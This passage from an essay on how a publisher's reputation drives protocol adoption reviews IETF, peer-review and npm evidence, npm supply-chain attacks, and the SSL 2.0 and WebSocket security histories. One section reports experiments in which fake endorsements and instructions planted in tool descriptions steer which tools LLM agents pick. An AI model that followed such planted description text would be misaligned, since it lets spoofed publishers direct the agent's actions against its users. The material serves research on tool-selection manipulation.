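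The effect of names disappeared in a second sample of 1,326 drafts that belonged to working groups. Groups often commission these drafts as part of their plans, and they got much closer attention, averaging about 12 email replies each compared with 5 for individual drafts. The IETF published 47 percent of them, against 7 percent of individual drafts. The publication rate for working group drafts by chairs was 18 percentage points higher than for others, but hiding the chair's name made a difference of only 0.1 points. Simcoe and Waguespack conclude that readers rely on names when they can't examine everything, and much less once they have decided that a proposal deserves their time.

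This fits Podolny's argument that status matters most when quality is most uncertain. But the working group result is weak evidence. Only about 54 of these drafts had a hidden chair, and the margin of error is about 16 points either way, so the effect could easily be as large as the one for individual drafts. Members of a group may also have known who was writing a draft they had asked for, even when "et al." replaced the name.

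### Whether the famous authors' work was worse

Simcoe and Waguespack applied Becker's test for double standards to 479 individual drafts that became RFCs, using later citations as a measure of quality.

Other RFCs cited the chairs' work more often than other authors' work. The people who write RFCs belong to the same community as the chairs, so this could be favouritism. Simcoe and Waguespack therefore also looked at citations from outside that community. Patents cited chairs and other authors about equally. Academic articles cited chairs somewhat less, but the difference was statistically significant only in the model with the most controls. Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively conclude that the names were a useful guide to quality, and I see little in their results that contradicts this.

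The test compares averages, so a few outstanding RFCs by chairs could hide a larger number that the IETF would have turned down from anyone else. Citations are also a poor guide to security, since people cite a protocol both when they build on it and when they attack it.

### Named authors in peer review

Reviewers of scientific papers judge one piece of work at a time, and experimenters can control exactly what the reviewers see. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, used a real paper by two members of their team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and Inoua is his former doctoral student. According to the news report *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous*, Smith had more than 54,000 citations on Google Scholar and Inoua had 42.

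The team submitted the paper to a finance journal, and potential reviewers received a description that named only Smith, only Inoua or nobody. In all, 821 researchers agreed to review the paper. Smith's name made them more willing, and 38.5 percent of those who saw it agreed. The names affected the reviewers' recommendations more. Among reviewers who saw only Inoua's name, 65 percent recommended rejection, compared with 48 percent of those who saw no name and 23 percent of those who saw only Smith's.

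The anonymous version separates the advantage of a famous name from the disadvantage of an obscure one. Compared with that version, Smith's name lowered the share of rejections by 25 percentage points and Inoua's raised it by 17, so an unknown name did worse than no name. An unknown publisher of a good protocol may face the same disadvantage. But the experiment used only one paper and one pair of names, and the names could suggest differences other than fame to a reviewer. Smith is also famous for economics, so reviewers of a finance paper had some reason to take his name seriously.

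In *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) studied the 500 submissions to a computer science conference on web search and data mining. Each paper went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and employers and two who couldn't. Seeing a famous author's name multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63, seeing a top university's name by 1.58, and seeing a top company's name by 2.10. A paper that would otherwise have a 30 percent chance of a favourable recommendation would have about a 47 percent chance if the reviewer saw a top company's name.

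The result for companies is the most relevant to protocols, because it concerns the reputation of the author's employer rather than the author's own. But a developer has more reason than a reviewer to look past the name, because the developer has to deal with the consequences of choosing a bad protocol, while a reviewer loses little by recommending a weak paper. The developer may have less time to do so, however.

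### Visible popularity

A famous name may matter mostly at the start, by bringing in the first few hundred users, whom others then follow. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) showed that people respond strongly to a visible count of earlier choices.

Researchers set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were split into eight separate groups and also saw how often earlier visitors in their group had downloaded each song. All eight groups started with the same songs and no downloads, so if quality alone decided success, the same songs should have been most popular in each.

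Visible counts made the popular songs more popular and the unpopular ones less so, and the winners differed from world to world. Both effects were stronger when the website listed the songs in order of popularity. Quality still had some effect, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any outcome was possible for the songs in between.

Developers see similar counts, such as the stars users give to projects on GitHub. If they respond as the music listeners did, a publisher whose name brings an early lead could keep that lead over an equally good rival. However, the experiment didn't test the effect of a name. It also probably understates the effect of counts on protocols, because network effects matter much less for songs.

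### Language models choosing tools

There seems to be no published experiment in which developers judge the same protocol under different publishers' names. The closest work from 2025 and 2026 tests language models, which now make some of these choices for people. An AI agent with access to several similar tools typically sees each tool's name, description and required inputs, but not its code.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models two identical tools and added a sentence to one tool's description. They ran each of 258 tasks with the tools in both orders, because models tend to pick whichever comes first. When the added sentence was "Developed by Google", OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used that tool correctly in 66.7 percent of cases and the unedited one in 46.5 percent, sometimes using both. Across six well-known companies, the tool with the company's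 name got 29 to 44 percent more use than the unedited one. The names had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model.

This is the most direct test of how a publisher's name affects the choice of tools, but it lacks an important control. The edited descriptions named only famous companies, so some of the gain may come from having a longer description or naming any developer at all. Adding the nearly meaningless phrase "This function is contributed to" raised GPT-4.1's use of a tool by 18 percent. A famous name also had a weak effect compared with boasting. GPT-4.1 used a tool more than seven times as often as an otherwise identical tool when the description called it the most effective function for the purpose and included an instruction to call it whenever possible.

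OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini responded most strongly to a name. It correctly used the tool marked "Trusted by OpenAI" in 76.0 percent of cases and the other tool in 8.8 percent. This may reflect a preference for its own maker rather than for famous companies in general. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested how two newer OpenAI models responded to a prestigious endorsement that named no one. Adding "Vouched for by well-known software architects" raised a tool's share of choices by 24 percentage points in GPT-5.4-mini. The increase in the smaller GPT-5.4-nano was 7 points and not statistically significant. Four kinds of praise together added about 43 points in both models. They also made GPT-5.4-nano more likely to choose a tool whose limits were too small for the job (51 percent of cases, up from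 16 percent).

Unusually, Wang's experiment included something close to a security question. In some trials, the praised tool asked for access to data that the task didn't require. Praise moved at most 3 percent of choices towards it. This is encouraging, but the user's request in those trials included a statement that the task needed no personal data, and users rarely specify that.

Larger effects of real names appear outside software. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 models choose products, hotels and scientific papers from search results. They took pairs of items that met the same requirements and swapped the websites the items appeared to come from. Every model chose the same item more often when it appeared under a preferred website's name, by 2.5 to 64.7 points depending on the model and the kind of item.

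Their other experiments help explain why. Song and colleagues invented pairs of shops and trained three small models on choices in which one shop had the better product 80 percent of the time. When the two products were equally good, the trained models still picked that shop 70 to 75 percent of the time. They had learned a reputation that was accurate in training and applied it where it was no longer informative. The preference for real shops also weakened when the experimenters added a missing price to both descriptions. The IETF readers likewise seem to have relied on names most when they knew least about the work.

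Models don't always apply a journal's reputation in one field to another. For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), Khan, Amani and colleagues attached different journals' names to papers and asked models to recommend reading for a seminar. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time for papers on health and medicine, but only 19 percent of the time for papers on computer vision. A careful reader would also give a journal's name less weight outside its field. However, some general-interest journals did well in every field, and telling models to ignore the source mostly failed.

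A publisher might also benefit simply because people write about it a lot. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) further trained one model on text full of references to a single provider's language-detection tool. The model's use of that tool rose from 0.6 to 12.8 percent, although the tool hadn't changed. Famous companies' tools presumably appear more often in ordinary training text too, so exposure would give them an advantage even if the model hadn't learned to associate those companies with trustworthiness.

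For ordinary tool choice, practical details can matter more than names. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, varied one part of a tool's listing at a time across five models. Changing server and tool names had weak and inconsistent effects. But when two otherwise identical email tools competed, renaming one tool's input from "to" to "recipient_id" cut that tool's share of choices to between 1 and 10 percent. The server and tool names were common and uncommon labels, not company brands, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of reputation. But it shows that a publisher could win many of these choices by designing a convenient interface.

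When a famous name sways a model, it may not be the name of the tool's real publisher. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026) points out that MCP requires tool names to be unique within one server, but doesn't require an identity that ties a tool to its provider across servers. Anyone can write "Developed by Google" in a tool's description, and a model that sees only the description can't check the claim. A company's reputation can therefore help a tool the company has never seen or reviewed.

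## How developers choose packages, and what npm shows about trust in names

On npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code, every package has a unique name, and only accounts with publishing rights, held by the package's maintainers, can release new versions under it. Developers have been choosing npm packages since 2010, so there is a long record of what they look at and what happens when a name misleads them.

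A package is code for a particular job, such as colouring text or sending email. A developer who needs that job done adds the package's name to a list of dependencies, and npm downloads the package and everything it depends on. The list often allows a range of versions, including ones that don't exist yet, so depending on a package can mean agreeing to run whatever its maintainers release next. A developer can freeze the versions with a lock file, but then security fixes don't arrive until somebody updates the file.

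Maintainers have a lot of power over the people who install their code. Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues explain in *Small World with High Risks* (2019) that packages can run scripts during installation with the user's own permissions, and that every package in a program can do anything the program can do. A package for colouring text, for example, can read files and use the network. When they studied npm, it did not systematically check code before publication or require the published code to match the source code on GitHub, where a careful developer would probably look.

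### What developers say they look for

Larios Vargas, Aniche and colleagues (2020), in *Selecting Third-Party Libraries*, interviewed 16 developers from 11 companies about libraries they had recently chosen. They identified 26 factors from the interviews and asked 115 other people how much each influenced their choices. Maturity and stability had a high influence for 62 percent, ease of use for 55 percent, documentation for 51 percent, security for 39 percent and popularity for 30 percent.

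These answers may understate the effect of popularity. Most interviewees considered a library's popularity, and one took the number of projects that depend on a library as a sign of its stability. Only half mentioned security, and one interviewee called it important but didn't look into it before choosing a library.

A developer at a bank described a stricter routine, in which a security team inspects each new library before anyone can use it. The economic models predict this for adopters with a lot to lose, though it is only one person's account. In the survey, just 4 percent said other teams in their organisation had a high influence on the choice.

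The 26 factors do not include which organisation publishes the library, so the survey respondents never rated that factor. The list came from open-ended interviews, so the omission suggests that publishers were not among the first things the interviewed developers thought of.

For *What are the characteristics of highly-selected packages?* (2022), Mujahid, Abdalkareem and Shihab surveyed 118 developers who used many npm packages and asked them to rate 17 factors in package selection on a scale of 1 to 5. Documentation averaged 4.64, downloads 4.30 and GitHub stars 3.97, all higher than whether the package relied on vulnerable code, at 3.70. The factor closest to the publisher's identity was whether a package had its own website, which the researchers treated as a sign of an organisation's support. It averaged only 2.67.

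But at least two of the 30 people who added further comments to the survey mentioned large companies. One gave extra credit to packages from companies that look after their open-source work, such as Facebook. The other thought a big company's support usually meant good practices, proper tests and a very good team. This is close to borrowed credibility, because the developer infers how carefully a team works from the size of its employer, but it isn't a pure case because both were thinking of companies with a record of publishing packages.

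Developers in other surveys put more weight on reputation. *Popularity and Innovation in Maven Central* (2025) describes a survey by Bogart and colleagues in which most of the reasons developers gave for choosing dependencies concerned reputation and popularity in the community. It also describes a study in which very well-known GitHub developers influenced which projects their followers contributed to. Contributing to a project is different from adopting it, but the study shows that an individual's fame can direct other developers' attention.

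None of these studies separates the effect of a name from that of the documentation, users and paid staff that usually come with it.

### Who does the review

Companies that skip review may still care about it. In 2022, Wermke, Klemmer and colleagues interviewed 25 developers, architects and engineers, each from a different industry project, for *Always Contribute Back*. Most of the projects had a policy or at least an established practice for including outside code. Many interviewees wanted more working hours, dedicated teams or better tools for auditing that code.

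The maintainers are short of time too. Peruma, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development*, surveyed 75 people who develop npm packages. Although 58 rated security as important or extremely important, only 29 reviewed their code for security before publishing. Many more, 60, protected their npm accounts with two-factor authentication. Lack of time was the most common obstacle, cited by 49.

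Peruma and colleagues sent 1,000 invitations, and people who care about security were probably more likely to answer, so the true share who review their code may be even lower. A developer who assumes that the maintainer has done a security review will often be wrong, and a protocol's adopters can make the same mistake about its publisher.

Developers do pay attention to maintainers' behaviour, but often only after they have adopted a package. In the same survey, 51 people had dropped a dependency over security concerns. Of these, 41 gave abandonment or deprecation as a reason, and 28 said the maintainer hadn't responded to security problems. *Beyond Stars* (2026) proposes giving developers some of this information earlier. It describes a tool that measures how quickly maintainers update their own dependencies and adopt security fixes, and suggests showing the results on each package's page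 beside its stars and downloads. An unknown maintainer could score better than a famous company on such a measure. However, a new package or protocol would have no history to measure.

### What the records of stars and downloads show

Mujahid and his co-authors compared the developers' answers with data on 2,527 npm packages, each with more than 100 other packages depending on it. They looked at how the most used fifth differed from the least used fifth. Downloads were the best predictor of which group a package belonged to, followed by stars, while having a website did not predict it.

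Vulnerabilities were also a good predictor. Packages were more likely to be in the most used group if a higher share of their versions had known vulnerabilities, even though the developers had said that they avoided vulnerable code.

They may still have been telling the truth, since popular packages get more scrutiny. *DCI* (2026), which proposes a single score for how far to trust a package, also cites a finding that maintainers of popular packages deal with vulnerabilities 32 percent faster. The result for downloads is partly circular, since npm downloads a package every time someone installs another package that depends on it. So Mujahid and colleagues show that popularity and use are correlated, but not that developers choose packages because they are popular.

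Use of npm packages is concentrated. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) counts 840,419 JavaScript repositories published as npm packages, but only 392,828 projects that any other project has ever depended on. Cascades and network effects could produce this pattern, but so could large differences in quality, especially since many packages are experiments that nobody else was meant to use.

If star counts do persuade developers, an unknown publisher might be able to buy the popularity that a famous one gets from its name. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, by He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), is the best evidence on this. They searched GitHub's records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns: accounts that gave a single star and then did almost nothing else, and groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories within a short time.

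The search found about 6 million suspected fake stars, and 18,617 repositories that had probably run campaigns to get them. By January 2025, about 90 percent of those repositories were gone from GitHub, compared with 5 percent of a random sample. This suggests the method mostly found real abuse, although He and colleagues stress that some of the repositories may be innocent. At the peak, in July 2024, one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month had a suspected campaign. Most of the suspected repositories seem to have been short-lived ones that offered pirated software or game cheats and delivered malware. Among those still online, AI projects were the largest legitimate category.

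Fake stars did little for adoption. Only 229 of the repositories had packages in npm or another registry, and 70 percent of those packages had no other package depending on them. A 1 percent increase in fake stars was associated with a 0.07 percent increase in real stars the following month, about a fifth of the effect of real stars. After two months the effect turned negative. He and colleagues note that this may not be causal, since an inexperienced maintainer might both buy stars and fail to attract users.

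Visible popularity had a much larger effect in the music experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts. But trying a song takes a few minutes, while a developer has to keep relying on a dependency and can see whether anyone is reporting bugs or answering questions. The repositories with fake stars probably also had less to offer than the songs did. These results don't rule out that an early lead helps a good package.

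A high star count is weak evidence of safety, even when the stars are real. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found that popular servers in the public MCP registry were only slightly less likely than others to have serious weaknesses.

### How many people an installation trusts

A developer may carefully choose one package and never look at the dozens that come with it. Zimmermann and colleagues mapped the 676,539 packages that npm held in April 2018. The average package had 2.8 direct dependencies, but installing it meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, because those dependencies had dependencies of their own. Installing a popular package meant trusting fewer maintainers, about 20.

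This gave a few people wide influence. Each of 391 maintainers could affect more than 10,000 packages, and the packages of 20 maintainers together reached more than half of the registry. These figures are upper limits on the damage a bad version could do, because they count every package that depends directly or indirectly on a maintainer's code. Lock files would protect some users, and others would install nothing before someone removed the bad version.

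The same concentration makes protection easier. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that vetting about 140 maintainers would halve the risk from compromised accounts. Vetting the code of the top 300 packages would roughly halve the number of unvetted packages that an average installation brings in, but someone would have to repeat the work for every release.

npm has grown a great deal since then. The 2018 data covered 5.4 million package versions, and *Assumptions to Evidence* (2025) gives a figure of 37 million. The exact counts of trusted packages and maintainers are therefore out of date. The underlying problem remains, though. Peruma and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 50 million dependency trees that found vulnerabilities in a quarter of library versions. They also cite research showing that most projects go on using a package after its maintainer has abandoned it, although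 more of them leave if the maintainer announces the fact.

### event-stream: a package handed to a stranger

Dominic Tarr wrote event-stream, a package that helped programs process streams of data, but by 2018 he no longer used it. A stranger offered to maintain it, and Tarr handed over the publishing rights. The stranger then removed Tarr as a maintainer and became the package's sole owner.

In September 2018 the new owner released a version of event-stream that depended on flatmap-stream, a small and apparently harmless package. A malicious version of flatmap-stream followed in October, and npm began installing it along with event-stream. The harmful code was encrypted and ran only inside Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, where it tried to steal the keys to accounts with large balances. It went unnoticed until November, when a developer investigated an odd warning message.

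Users trusted event-stream because of its genuine record, but the maintainer who had built that record had left. Reviewing the package a year earlier would not have helped, because the harmful code didn't exist yet. The package wasn't an especially attractive target. Zimmermann and colleagues found that 5,466 other packages depended on it directly or indirectly, and that 1,165 packages had at least as great a reach.

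### chalk and debug: a stolen account

Josh Junon maintained chalk, which colours text in terminals, and debug, which prints diagnostic messages. On 8 September 2025 Junon received an email, seemingly from npm, with a request to update the account's two-factor authentication. A link in the email led to a fake site that captured the login details, which the attacker used to publish malicious versions of 18 packages.

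Together, these packages had more than 2 billion downloads a week. When the malicious code ran in a browser, it replaced the recipient's address in cryptocurrency payments with the attacker's. Other developers spotted the change quickly, and Junon and npm removed the bad versions within hours. The attacker seems to have stolen very little.

Two-factor authentication didn't prevent the theft, because a fake site can pass a one-time code to the real site while the code is still valid. Choosing a maintainer with a better record wouldn't have helped either, since Junon's was excellent. Most of the people exposed were using Junon's packages only because something else they had chosen depended on them.

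### Shai-Hulud: a worm that spread through maintainers

The Shai-Hulud worm appeared on npm about a week later. When a developer installed an infected package, a script searched the developer's machine for passwords and access tokens and posted what it found in a public GitHub repository. If it found an npm publishing token, it used the token to release infected versions of the developer's own packages. Anyone who installed those could then pass the infection on.

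The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported more than 500 compromised packages. Some belonged to CrowdStrike, a large security company, so even a strong reputation in security did not guarantee that a package was safe. In November 2025 a second version of the worm infected packages from several well-known software companies, including Zapier and Postman.

Every infected release came from an account authorized to publish it, so it looked to npm and to users like an ordinary update from a maintainer they already trusted. The worm also showed how an attack could spread from one maintainer to the next through the links that Zimmermann and colleagues had mapped, without the attacker having to deceive each maintainer separately.

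### postmark-mcp: someone else's name

Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. It had put the code for an MCP server on GitHub but hadn't published it on npm. Someone unconnected with the company copied the code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp.

The first 15 versions worked as expected. In September 2025 the impostor released version 1.0.16, which had one extra line of code that sent the impostor a hidden copy of every email, including any invoices and password resets. Koi Security, which discovered this, estimated that the package had about 1,500 downloads a week. Postmark told its customers that it had nothing to do with the package.

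npm had ensured that only one package could be called postmark-mcp, but it hadn't checked whether the owner of that name had any connection with Postmark. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a company's reputation attracting users to code that the company had never seen. It would have been just as easy with a worse product behind the name, since the impostor only had to copy working code and wait.

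### How far the comparison with protocols holds

In all four cases, the attackers exploited trust that someone else had earned. One developer in Peruma and colleagues' survey thought this was true of npm in general, saying that every significant incident had involved an account takeover or a malicious or burnt-out maintainer, and that none had been caused by an ordinary vulnerability.

A new protocol that carries a famous company's name usually does come from that company, as MCP came from Anthropic. Better account security and signed releases would make npm's names more reliable, but with a flawed specification they would only confirm who published it, and wouldn't make an optional security check compulsory.

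A review of a package can become worthless with the next release, as event-stream's users found out, whereas a review of a specification stays useful until the text changes. The npm attacks are therefore poor evidence about whether an earlier review would reduce the harm from a new protocol, and they could make early review look less useful than it is.

The attack on chalk and debug was also relatively easy to undo because users could go back to earlier versions that were sound, which isn't possible when a protocol's design has been flawed from the start.

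A flaw in genuine code from a famous publisher is a better npm comparison for a new protocol. React, a widely used package for building web pages, came from Facebook, and a developer in the 2022 survey cited it as an example of how a big company's backing improves quality. In December 2025, React's maintainers disclosed a flaw in a newer feature that passes data between browsers and servers. Anyone who could send a request to an affected server could run their own code on it. The packages were authentic, and no one had stolen an account. The maintainers released a fix within days of learning of the flaw, so the backing may well have helped with the repair, though it hadn't prevented the mistake. One case can't show whether an unknown publisher would have done better or worse.

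The two kinds of danger can occur together, because much of the software that uses a protocol comes from package registries. Padilla (2026) notes in *Exposed by Design* that developers distribute MCP servers for local use mainly through npm and its Python equivalents, and compares the MCP ecosystem to early npm, with many single-author packages and little security review. Kraishan found that 370 servers in the MCP registry had moved to a different host but kept their names. Many of these moves may be routine, but someone who had approved such a server by name would get no warning that it had moved. The publisher's own SDK is also a package, so an attacker who stole a maintainer's account could compromise it without changing the specification.

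npm also provides a useful baseline for judging how much a famous name matters. Millions of projects run code by maintainers whose names mean nothing to the people who install it, and usually without reviewing it. Developers were skipping security review long before famous AI companies began publishing protocols, so a famous name isn't needed to explain why they did it again.

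## Case histories from the early web: SSL and WebSocket

The npm attackers exploited trust that belonged to other people. In the next two cases nobody impersonated anyone, and the flaws were in the protocols themselves. In 1995 Netscape's browser came with version 2.0 of the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), a protocol for encrypting traffic between a browser and a website. In 2010 Google's Chrome came with an unfinished draft of WebSocket, which lets a browser and a website keep a connection open so that either can send a message at any time. (The NSA also compares MCP with early web protocols.)

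Twenty years after Netscape released SSL 2.0, millions of servers still accepted it. Google replaced the flawed WebSocket draft in under two years.

| | SSL 2.0 | WebSocket |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 1995 | By April 2009 |
| Wide adoption | By 1996 | Autumn 2010 |
| First substantial outside security analysis | 1995 or 1996 | November 2010 |
| Fix in the specification | 1996 | 2011 |

The SSL dates are approximate and too close together to show whether adoption came before review. For WebSocket, "wide adoption" means adoption by other browser makers, because few websites ever used the flawed draft.

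### What was wrong with SSL 2.0

An SSL connection starts with a handshake, in which the browser and the server exchange lists of the ciphers they support and agree on a secret key. SSL 2.0 didn't protect these lists from tampering, so an attacker who controlled part of the network could delete the strong ciphers, and the browser would then pick a weak one.

The weakest ciphers used 40-bit keys because American law restricted the export of strong encryption. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. *Randomness and the Netscape Browser*, by Goldberg and Wagner, reports that several people had already used spare time on many computers to break such keys by trying every value, in as little as 30 hours.

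SSL 2.0 also used the same key to encrypt messages and to detect changes to them, so a weak cipher undermined both. An attacker could cut a connection short, and the other side couldn't tell this from a normal ending.

A program could follow the specification perfectly and still have all these flaws. SSL 3.0, released in 1996, had a new handshake that ends with both sides checking that they have seen the same messages, which reveals any tampering.

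### Netscape's random numbers

Netscape's code had a separate flaw. A browser's secret key has to be unpredictable, but Netscape's Unix browser derived the key from only the time, its own process ID, and the process ID of the program that had started it. Anyone who could guess these values could work out the key.

Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, two PhD students at Berkeley, showed how easy this was. An attacker with an account on the same machine could look up both identification numbers and learn the time to the nearest second by watching network traffic. That left a million possible values for the microseconds, which took about 25 seconds to test. Without an account the attack was harder, but a supposedly 128-bit key had at most 47 unpredictable bits.

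Netscape wouldn't release the details of this code, so the students reconstructed it from the finished program. At the end of August, Goldberg (1995) told a cryptography mailing list in *Netscape's RNG* that someone on the list had suggested looking there. Netscape released a corrected browser very soon after the students announced the attack. The repair was easy because the browser alone chose the key, so updating it protected the user even if the server stayed the same.

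An earlier review would probably have caught this flaw. Cryptographers had long known that generating random numbers is easy to get wrong, so a competent reviewer would have checked how the code did it. In a message quoted in Timothy May's *Re: netscape's response* (1995), Jeff Weinstein, who had taken over Netscape's security library, admitted that he had not thought to examine this part of the code.

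Goldberg and Wagner report that Jim Bidzos of the encryption company RSA Data Security said he had offered to review the security of Netscape's browser before its first release, and that Netscape had declined. Bidzos had an interest in making outside review look necessary, but his story is plausible. After the flaw became public, Netscape published the code for its patch, and its cryptographer Taher ElGamal asked outside experts to help check the fix, as his *Random seed* (1995) shows.

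### Twenty years of SSL 2.0

The design flaws were much harder to remove. A browser that supported only SSL 2.0 couldn't connect to a server that accepted only SSL 3.0, so a website that dropped the old version too early would lose visitors. Many servers therefore accepted both.

Transport Layer Security (TLS) succeeded SSL. According to a correction in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, the TLS specification warned from its first version in 1999 that programs would stop sending SSL 2.0's opening message "with all due haste". The IETF formally banned SSL 2.0 only in March 2011, when it published RFC 6176, Turner and Polk's *Prohibiting SSL 2.0* (2011), and it can't force server operators to comply.

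Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (*DROWN*, 2016) scanned the internet five years after the ban on SSL 2.0 and found that about 6 million servers for encrypted websites, or 17 percent of the total, still accepted it. The share was 10 percent among those with certificates that browsers trusted, and 28 percent among servers on the main port for passing email between servers.

Most administrators saw little danger in leaving SSL 2.0 enabled because modern browsers would never use it. Email servers often send messages unencrypted if encryption fails, so accepting even bad encryption also seemed sensible. Some administrators believed they had turned SSL 2.0 off, but a bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, let an unusual client connect with SSL 2.0 anyway.

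The DROWN attack showed that the old version was dangerous even to people who never used it. Many organisations used the same private key on several servers. An attacker could record encrypted connections to a modern website, alter the encrypted secret from one of them, and send it to an old server with the same key. Each reply revealed a little about the secret. After recording about 1,000 connections and making about 40,000 to the old server, the attacker could expect to decrypt one of the recorded connections. Aviram and colleagues did the computing in under eight hours for 440 dollars.

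A company could remove SSL 2.0 from its website and remain exposed if an old mail server with the same key still accepted it. Including those exposed through shared keys, 33 percent of encrypted websites were vulnerable, almost twice the share that accepted SSL 2.0 themselves, though this figure measures exposure rather than harm.

SSL 2.0 is good evidence that a flaw can be hard to remove once a protocol is in wide use, but by 2016 lock-in no longer explained why servers still supported it. Almost any website could have dropped it without losing visitors. Website owners had little reason to check an old setting until someone demonstrated an attack. In response to the DROWN attack, OpenSSL's developers made it impossible to configure a server in the vulnerable way. Administrators still had to install the update, but they no longer had to choose the right setting.

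### WebSocket and the confused proxies

Normally a website can send data to a browser only when the browser requests it. This is awkward for chat and games, because the browser has to keep sending requests. Mozilla's *WebSockets in Firefox* (2010) cites a report that Google Wave, a collaboration tool, sent several kilobytes of extra data for almost every keystroke.

The WHATWG, a group of browser developers, started work on WebSocket, and the IETF later took it over. Google enabled WebSocket in Chrome's developer version in December 2009 and released it to ordinary users in Chrome 4 the following month. By April 2010 the draft had changed again, partly to improve security, and Mozilla was waiting for agreement that the protocol was finished enough to release to a few hundred million people.

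Before proxies caused problems for WebSocket, Willison (2009), in *31st December 2009*, credited the developer Bret Taylor with "the million dollar question" of how existing proxies would handle the new protocol. A proxy passes on web requests for many people, such as everyone in an office, and often stores copies of popular files. Some proxies do this without users knowing about them.

A WebSocket connection begins with a message much like an ordinary web request, with an instruction to switch protocols. Some proxies ignored the instruction and treated whatever came next as more web requests. A malicious page could exploit this by sending text through WebSocket that looked like a request for a file from another site. The attacker's server would reply with a malicious file, and the proxy would store it under the other site's address. Anyone behind the proxy who requested the real file would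 then get the attacker's.

The attacker might choose the Google Analytics script, for instance, which about 57 percent of the top 10,000 websites used.

In *Talking to Yourself for Fun and Profit*, Huang, Chen and colleagues tested how often this worked by spending 100 dollars on online advertisements in November 2010. Each advertisement tried to make the viewer's proxy store a fake file in place of one from the researchers' own server. The handshake worked 47,338 times, and the proxy stored the fake file in 8 of those cases, or about one in 6,000. Each success could affect everyone who used the same proxy.

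The rate is only a rough guide, because the researchers spent a fifth of the budget on advertisements in the Philippines and imitated WebSocket in Flash, a browser plug-in, rather than using Chrome's own version.

One of the researchers, Adam Barth, worked for Google, so the analysis was only partly independent. This favours famous publishers, since a small one probably couldn't have employed somebody with Barth's expertise. Still, the analysis came about ten months after Chrome 4. The reviewer for the IETF's Security Directorate examined an even later draft, the tenth by the IETF's numbering, according to its *Protocol Action*.

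Barth told the IETF's WebSocket group about the results on 26 November. On 8 December, Mozilla's *WebSocket disabled in Firefox 4* (2010) announced that the feature would be off in the next test version and in the final release. Opera also turned it off by default.

Many developers objected that the proxies were at fault. They had a point, but nobody knew how long replacing those proxies would take, and Huang and colleagues couldn't identify the makers. The critics were also right that Flash and Java had the same weakness. In a later test, the attack worked about twelve times as often through Flash as through WebSocket, so switching off WebSocket did little at first for people who had Flash installed. Anne van Kesteren acknowledged this problem when he announced Opera's decision in *Disabling the WebSocket protocol* (van Kesteren, 2010), but he held browsers to "higher standards".

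### How masking works

Huang and colleagues proposed scrambling everything a page sends through WebSocket so that it can't look like a web request. The IETF group adopted a simpler version, called masking.

For each chunk of data, the browser picks a random 32-bit number, the mask. It repeats the mask along the length of the data and flips every bit of the data where the mask has a 1. The letter G, for example, is 01000111 in binary. If the mask for that position is 10110010, the browser sends 11110101. The browser sends the mask along with the data, so the server can flip the same bits to recover the G.

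Masking stops a malicious page from controlling the bytes that reach the proxy. The browser has to pick the mask after it receives the data, because if the page had the mask in advance, it could send data that masking would turn into a web request. Masking doesn't keep the data secret, since anyone who watches the connection can also remove the mask.

Huang and colleagues had preferred a proper cipher, but it slowed down small messages considerably. Because the simple mask repeats, an attacker can still control some patterns in the data, though the researchers knew of no way to use this in an attack. The IETF had fixed the flaw by the seventh WebSocket draft, in 2011, and published the final standard, RFC 6455, that December.

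### Why repairing WebSocket was cheap

The repair did break things. When Chrome moved to the tenth draft in August 2011, Yoshino (2011) warned in *New WebSocket Protocol* that existing services might stop working until their owners upgraded the servers. But the code in web pages could stay the same. Developers had been through a similar change in June 2010, when Google switched to an incompatible draft and Ukai (2010) promised in *WebSocket Protocol Updated* to follow the latest draft "rather than worrying about breaking changes".

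Few websites depended on WebSocket. Even in 2012 only 0.15 percent of sites used it, mostly for customer support chat, according to jathanism's conference talk notes, *Hacking with WebSockets* (2012). Sites that wanted to reach everyone already needed an alternative, because Internet Explorer didn't support WebSocket. Pusher, which sold WebSocket services, told its customers in *It's not WebSockets it's your broken proxy* that it would use Flash for people with Firefox or Opera.

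A commenter on Mozilla's announcement said that their company's internal call centre had stopped working when staff updated Firefox, and that the company had switched to Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome.

That comment shows what a browser maker risks by refusing a rival's feature. Mozilla and Opera could take that risk because they had users of their own, and WebSocket could hardly become a web standard without their support. briansmith's *disable and/or remove WebSockets for gecko 2.0 due to security problems* quotes a message in which an Apple engineer also raised the possibility of disabling WebSocket in Safari. In 1995 no rival browser was popular enough to put similar pressure on Netscape.

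Mozilla removed WebSocket while Firefox 4 was still in testing, and noted that getting everyone to update a finished browser was almost impossible.

### Reputation or control of the browser

Netscape and Google were well known, but each also controlled a popular browser. That gave them distribution power, the ability to put a protocol in users' hands without persuading them to choose it. Reputation, by contrast, changes what people believe about a protocol. In the earlier models, reputation raises p, the probability that the protocol is sound, while distribution power supplies the network of users that makes adoption worthwhile.

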